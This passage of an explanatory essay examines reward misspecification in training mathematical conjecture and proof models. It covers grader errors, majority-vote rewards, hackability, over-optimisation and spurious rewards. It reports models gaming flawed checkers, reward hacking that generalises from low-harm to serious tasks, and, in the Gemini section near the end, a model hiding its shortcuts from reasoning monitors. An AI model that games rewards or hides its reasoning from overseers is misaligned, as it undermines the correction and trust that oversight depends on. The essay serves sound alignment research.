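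The researchers also gave a second judge, apparently another language model, 30 proofs from late in the run that had received perfect grades. It passed 17%, called 50% partly correct and rejected 33%. The sample is small and the second judge also makes mistakes. One proof with a perfect grade was meant to show that no odd square above 1 can be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with whole numbers x and y above 1. The second judge rejected it on the grounds that 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), but that fraction equals 8, and 9 cannot be written in this form. The statement is still false, because 225 = (26² − 1)/(2² − 1), so the first grader was wrong to give the proof a perfect grade.

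Training the grader may not be enough to fix this. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved graders' results on proofs but not their precision on final-answer problems. It concludes that current models often reward style or procedure rather than valid mathematics.

MiniMax designed its next grader to reject doubtful proofs. Simple rules first remove malformed answers, and a model then strips out the stylistic template. Three judges grade what remains, two with a marking scheme and one without, and the lowest grade becomes the reward. If the judges erred independently, and each passed 10% of bad proofs and 90% of good ones, all three would pass only 0.1% of the bad proofs but also only 73% of the good ones.

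MiniMax accepts that its grader will reject some good proofs, because training amplifies a rewarded error, whereas a rejected good proof is usually just one lost example. The company also reports that the extra grading noticeably slows training. The resulting model argues cautiously and uses exhaustive case analysis even on fairly routine problems. Experts later confirmed all nine of its selected competition solutions that had received full marks. Those solutions had come through a long search with repeated grading, so they are weak evidence of how often the new grader errs during training.

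### When the majority supplies the answers

Training on majority answers can work well at first, even when most of those answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Zuo and colleagues in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards assigned to individual answers were correct. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so most of them don't match the majority answer even when it is wrong, and they correctly receive no reward.

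This protection disappears as training makes the answers more alike. In a run by He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising because the model was learning to produce answers that matched each other.

A program that also invents the questions can make this worse. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes R-Zero, a 2025 system that trains a proposer and a solver together from scratch. The solver's majority answer serves as the key, and the proposer looks for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, which are the ones where a majority is least reliable. Liao and colleagues, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, report that the majority answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test, and on 73% of the harder competition problems in AIME 2024.

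### Checks and what they cost

Rechecking only the accepted statements is the safeguard that requires the least work, since there are far fewer of them. In the first example, a second checker would check 39 statements instead of 1,000. If it also wrongly accepted 2% of false statements, independently of the first checker, and accepted every real proof, the expected number of accepted false statements would fall from 19 to 0.4, and about 2% of the rewards would go to false statements.

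Independent checks are hard to get from language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provide about as much information as two independent votes. A second Lean kernel written by other people is a more independent check, but it checks the same formal statement, so it cannot detect an error in translating the original statement into Lean.

A trusted checker can also require too many resources to use at every training step. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one at every tenth step turned an otherwise permanent plateau into a temporary one. They needed it at every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the word that fooled the faulty checker.

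Another option is to try to prove the negation of each accepted statement. With 32 attempts each, this takes 1,248 attempts for the 39 statements, or about 4% of the 32,000 already made on the full 1,000. AlphaProof chooses at random whether to prove or disprove a statement, which uses a much larger share, about half of all attempts. If the prover refutes 12 of the 19 false statements, the share of rewards that goes to false statements drops from 49% to 26%. If Lean accepts proofs of both a statement and its negation, the checker has a fault.

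This doesn't help with the claim about fractions, because the faulty Lean version is true, so its negation has no proof. Computing the original sum for a few values of n would expose the error. Many claims have no such quick test, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

Vacuous statements need a different test. The prover can try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, or a program can look for an object that satisfies all of them. If the hypotheses are that a magma has at least two elements and obeys the singleton law, the contradiction takes one step. Other contradictions may be as hard to find as the proof of a deep theorem, so failing to find one doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent. Finding an object that satisfies them does show this, but requiring one will also exclude good theorems about objects that are hard to construct.

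### Votes confirmed by proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu et al., 2026) combines majority voting with proof checking in Lean. A model answers each problem eight times, and other models translate the problem and the most common answer into Lean and look for a proof. If they find one, every attempt with that answer earns a reward of 1. If they don't, the majority answer gets a small penalty, and each other answer gets a small reward or penalty depending on how common it is among the non-majority answers. The method needs no answer key, and across three models its average test results were within about a third of a point of those from training on known answers.

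The researchers also tried other rewards for cases without a proof. Giving no reward lowered the average by 1.3 points, and rewarding the majority lowered it by 6.1 points. They conclude that rewarding an unconfirmed majority is harmful. But rewarding the majority with or without a proof amounts to ordinary majority voting, and their separate run of that method scored about 4 points higher. Either the runs differed in some other way or chance alone can move the average that far, so the 1.3-point gap is weak evidence.

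Confirming correct answers by proof also takes many attempts. One attempt confirmed only about 30% of them, and it took 16 to confirm nearly 90%. The extra attempts did not make the accepted answers more reliable. About 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to translation and to the check on the translation.

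The 84.5% figure depends on what share of the proposed answers were right. In one run, the majority answer was right about half the time at the start. If about half the answers in this test were also right, the pipeline accepted 88% of the right answers and about 16% of the wrong ones. If only 5% of the proposals were true, as in the first example, 78% of the accepted statements would be false at the same acceptance rates.

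## How this compares with misspecified rewards elsewhere

The reward stops matching what the designers want when a faulty checker accepts a false statement, or when a rule gives its highest reward to statements that nobody can prove. Researchers have studied such mismatches in tasks from traffic control to question answering, and their definitions help separate rewards that are merely inexact from those that can do harm.

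### Misspecified, hackable and over-optimised rewards

The definitions compare two rewards. The true reward scores what the designers want, and the proxy is the reward that training uses. A proxy is misspecified if it does not match the true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe three kinds of mismatch, using traffic as the example:

- Misweighting: the proxy covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, such as too small a penalty for acceleration. A conjecturer's reward has this fault if difficulty counts for too much and relevance for too little.
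- Ontological misspecification: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A low solve rate is a similar substitute for depth.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers only part of the domain, such as highways but not local streets. The tests of HypothesiX's inequality covered only Q = 30 and Q = 210.

Pan and colleagues trained programs on nine misspecified proxies in four simulated tasks. With five of the proxies, more capable programs earned less true reward. In one traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway outnumbered it and never had to slow down, but it also lengthened the average commute. With four of the five harmful proxies, the change came abruptly as the networks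 grew, so good behaviour from a small conjecturer is little evidence of how a larger one trained on the same reward will behave.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could do harm at all. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

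where J is the average reward, as before. Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms.

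Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is demanding because a proxy must match the relative sizes of the true rewards as well as their order. Suppose the true reward is 0 for a falsehood, 0.2 for a routine lemma and 1 for a deep theorem, while the proxy gives 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the three outputs in the same order. But a conjecturer that produces 40% deep theorems and 60% falsehoods scores 0.4 on both rewards, while one that produces only lemmas scores 0.2 on the true reward and 0.5 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the two conjecturers in the wrong order.

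Almost every practical reward is hackable under the definition Skalse and colleagues use. They acknowledge that this definition is conservative, since it requires only that a harmful change exists, not that training would make it.

Over-optimisation concerns what training does make happen. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. The main measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large "gold" model stand in for human raters, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against the proxies. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the original. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest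 proxy score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d). The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes when n is about 150. By the time n reaches about 24 million, the chosen answers are no better than the original model's.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a simple model of why the true reward can fall. It writes the proxy as

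r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature, and α, now a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on acceptability. Suppose a judge of conjectures has α = 0.4 and the spurious feature is polish. A sound but plain conjecture earns 0.4, a polished falsehood 0.6 and a plain falsehood 0. At first they make up 36%, 4% and 60% of the output, so 90% of the statements that earn anything are sound. Training multiplies each share by e^(r/λ) and rescales the total to 100%. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, and so stronger optimisation.

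| Strength of optimisation | Average proxy reward | Share of sound conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 36% |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 65% |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.48 | 54% |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.57 | 14% |

Over-optimisation starts once λ falls below about 0.18. Before that, the reward helps by removing plain falsehoods.

Random errors in a judge are less dangerous than flaws a model can learn to exploit. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, each extra point of proxy brings half a point of true reward. They observed the true reward fall as the proxy rose, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation. A proof checker that errs at random differs in the same way from one with a flaw that a conjecturer can learn.

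They also found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, which is in some tension with Pan and colleagues' results. The tasks differ too much for us to tell which pattern a conjecturer would follow.

### Whether hacking is a separate fault

Some critics reject the word "hacking". They argue that training reinforces whatever earned the reward, and the model has simply found a high point of the reward function. The fault is then only misspecification, and the word "hacking" describes the designers' surprise. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) partly agrees, noting that such behaviour often optimises the objective exactly as written. This view fits conjecture generation well, because a program that proposes falsehoods under the reward 1 − p is producing the statements that the formula scores highest.

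But a reward can be misspecified without being hackable, as with the robot that earns nothing for cleaning the kitchen. *AI Finds A Way* separates flawed rewards, which designers must rewrite, from loosely constrained environments, which they must repair. The boat that circled for points exploited a flawed reward, whereas Eurisko's heuristic took credit for other discoveries by exploiting an unprotected record. A critic can object that the reward and the environment together specify the task, and *AI Finds A Way* accepts that the boundary is fuzzy. Still, a designer needs to know whether to change the reward formula or fix a bug in Lean.

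A stronger reply is that the amount of hacking depends on the model as well as the reward. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model to exploit rewards in tasks where this did little harm raised its rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. A fault in the serious tasks' own rewards cannot explain this rise, because it came from training on other tasks. The transfer may be weaker elsewhere, since the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure. *Why do models task game* also raises the possibility that a general propensity underlies several kinds of bad behaviour.

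Recent work has started to measure such tendencies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. These tendencies can also decline. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

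### When paying for a false statement is not a mistake

A reward for false statements is misspecified only if the designers don't want what it produces. Suppose they give a small reward for any statement in a neglected area of algebra. The conjecturer proposes a wide range of statements, most of them false, and the prover trains on the few it can prove. If the designers wanted exploration, the false statements are a side effect of it and the reward works as intended. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that designers of earlier reinforcement learning systems deliberately used spurious rewards to improve exploration.

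One test of whether a reward is misspecified is whether its designers would still endorse the behaviour that maximises it. They should work out what that behaviour is rather than judge by early samples, which may be good only because training has not yet found anything that scores higher. The answer also depends on their aims. Fajtlowicz could use a refuted conjecture to improve Graffiti's table of graphs, but the designer of a theorem library could not use it.

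| Ground for reward | Behaviour that earns the most | Would the designers endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Form: a flat bonus for length | Padding, or postponing a proof | No |
| Form: a potential-based bonus | The same as without the bonus | Yes, if they endorse the original reward |
| Proof | Any theorem that the prover always proves | Only if they exclude trivial theorems |
| Difficulty: 1 − p | Falsehoods | No |
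| Difficulty: 1 − p, but 0 if no attempt succeeds | Theorems that the prover rarely proves, including cluttered ones | Only if something else ensures relevance |
| Refutation: paid to the prover | Refuting false statements from a fixed supply | Yes |
| Refutation: paid to the conjecturer | Obvious falsehoods | No |
| Fit to examples | Statements whose counterexamples are missing from the table | Yes, if they want statements to test; no, if they want theorems |
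| A judge's approval | Statements that the judge overrates | No |

The test is less strict than unhackability because it considers only the best policy, not every change along the way. A reward can fail it and still be useful for a while. Bailey and colleagues' self-play system without a Guide beat ordinary reinforcement learning even as its conjectures became artificially complex, and the true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before it fell. Passing the test does not guarantee progress, because a learner rewarded only for deep theorems may never receive any reward.

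### Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language models that state falsehoods confidently. The researchers asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even a random guess at a birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

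Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model then gains by answering only if its confidence is above t, which is also the silence threshold for a conjecturer with L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75%, their text gives a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

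The mathematics is the same, but the designers want opposite behavior. Someone who asks an assistant for a date may take the answer as true, so the assistant's designers want it to stay silent when it is unsure. A conjecturer's statement goes to a prover, which tests it. If the conjecturer proposed only statements that were at least 90% likely to be true, it would miss most of the statements worth testing. A grader that rewards guessing can therefore pass the endorsement test for a conjecturer, though it fails for an assistant.

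The difference shrinks when conjectures go straight to people. Mathematicians have spent weeks on Graffiti's false conjectures. A confidence level attached to each conjecture would help them choose which to work on, and a penalty like the one Kalai and colleagues propose could train a conjecturer to report that level honestly.

Grading also explains only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues show that a model makes errors even when it learns from error-free text, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any grading takes place. Better grading can't supply the missing facts, though it can train a model to admit when it doesn't know them.

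### When random and wrong rewards improved a model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a misspecified reward can look surprisingly successful. They used reinforcement learning with different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
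| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

The result for random rewards is the strangest, because such rewards carry no information. If every answer s earns the same reward c on average, the average update under the simple rule is

c Σ π(s) ∇ log π(s) = c ∇ Σ π(s) = 0,

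since the probabilities always add up to 1. Something other than the reward must therefore have moved the model.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the movement to clipping, a feature of the training method that limits how much one update can gain by changing a probability. If the limit is 20%, raising a word's probability from 0.02 brings no further gain beyond 0.024, but a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping therefore limits increases in rare choices more than in common ones, so even random rewards can strengthen habits the model already has. Shao and colleagues identified one such habit in the Qwen model, reasoning by writing computer code. Llama and OLMo models, which have different habits, did not benefit in the same way.

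Other researchers dispute how much reasoning improved. Several explanations are compatible with one another:

- Leaked answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen models had seen test problems before, so that training helped them recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces this recall to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what it sets out to explain.
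- Less varied output. *Exploration vs Exploitation* finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Its training data does not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, which makes leaked training problems an unlikely cause.
- Repaired formatting. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that up to about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can prevent a final answer. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training.
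- Low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the reported baselines with official or standardised results and concluded that some gains partly reflect baselines that researchers had measured too low.

Much of the ability was evidently there before training. The strongest evidence is that a worked example in the prompt raised the score by 24.4 points, more than random rewards did. Scoring software can also complicate such comparisons. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which examines how much of the gain outside the training subject comes from answer format, reports that when the answer extracted for a multiple-choice question isn't a letter, Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code searches the text for one.

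Spurious rewards can also help models other than Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though the model almost never reasoned in code. They did not help it on the other tasks, which suggests that spurious rewards work when a model is already suited to the task.

The main lesson for conjecture generation is that a prover may improve after its conjecturer is rewarded for false statements even if those statements contributed nothing. A comparison run with random rewards would show how much of the gain comes from training itself. Random rewards also show a limit of the formal definitions. Their average is constant, so every behaviour maximises them equally and they count as unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' theorem. Training on them still changed the model, because the learning method has its own biases, which no analysis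 of the reward can reveal.

### When a penalty hides the fault

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

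If those features track the number of shortcuts, shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. Unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem grew. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

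Filters on the form of a conjecture carry a similar risk. The Guide in Self-Guided Self-Play would give the earlier disjunction about n² + n no reward because of its cluttered conclusion, but the following statement is logically equivalent:

If n² + n + 41 is not prime, 2ⁿ − 1 is not prime and n² + 1 is not a perfect square, then n² + n is even.

The rewritten statement now has the simplest possible conclusion. The Guide's rubric deducts one point for the useless hypotheses, so a statement with a relevance of 3 would score 5 instead of 0. A conjecturer could learn to rewrite statements this way if the hypotheses still distracted the prover often enough. The number of disjunctions would then fall, as the number of suspicious words did, but the statements would be no less cluttered. Bailey and colleagues did not report such a change, and their Guide might rate the statement irrelevant.

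Two differences make the problem easier to handle in conjecture generation. First, a cluttered conjecture remains visible, whereas Google's penalty removed evidence that people could have used to notice shortcuts. Second, designers can test a conjecture's substance, because Lean can identify hypotheses that a proof does not use, and a program can then delete them and measure the solve rate of what remains. The statement above would shrink to the claim that n² + n is even, which a competent prover always proves, so its difficulty reward would drop to 0. MiniMax's proof grader similarly strips out the stylistic template before grading instead of penalising it.

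### Where the comparisons fail

Designers of conjecture generators can use Lean to check proofs exactly, apart from bugs, and rewarding only checked proofs removes most rewards for false statements. Most designers of assistants have no such check, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a traffic policy serves a city or an answer serves its reader. But Lean checks only the truth of the formal statement. Conjecture generators still rely on proxies for depth, relevance and interest, and the results on hackability and over-optimisation apply fully to those proxies.

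A false conjecture also does little harm when the program discards it. It mostly wastes some of the prover's attempts, whereas a false date can mislead a user. The waste can add up: if 65% of a conjecturer's output is false, as in the earlier example with the reward 1 − p, about two-thirds of the prover's attempts on its statements are bound to fail. But designers can measure this waste and stop the run, so some rewards that would be reckless in a medical system are acceptable here.

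The harm could be greater if developers later used the same model for other work. A conjecturer that has learned to exploit a judge might carry the habit over, as the model trained on low-harm tasks did. Bailey and colleagues measured theorem proving, not behaviour on other tasks, so their results do not show whether this would happen.
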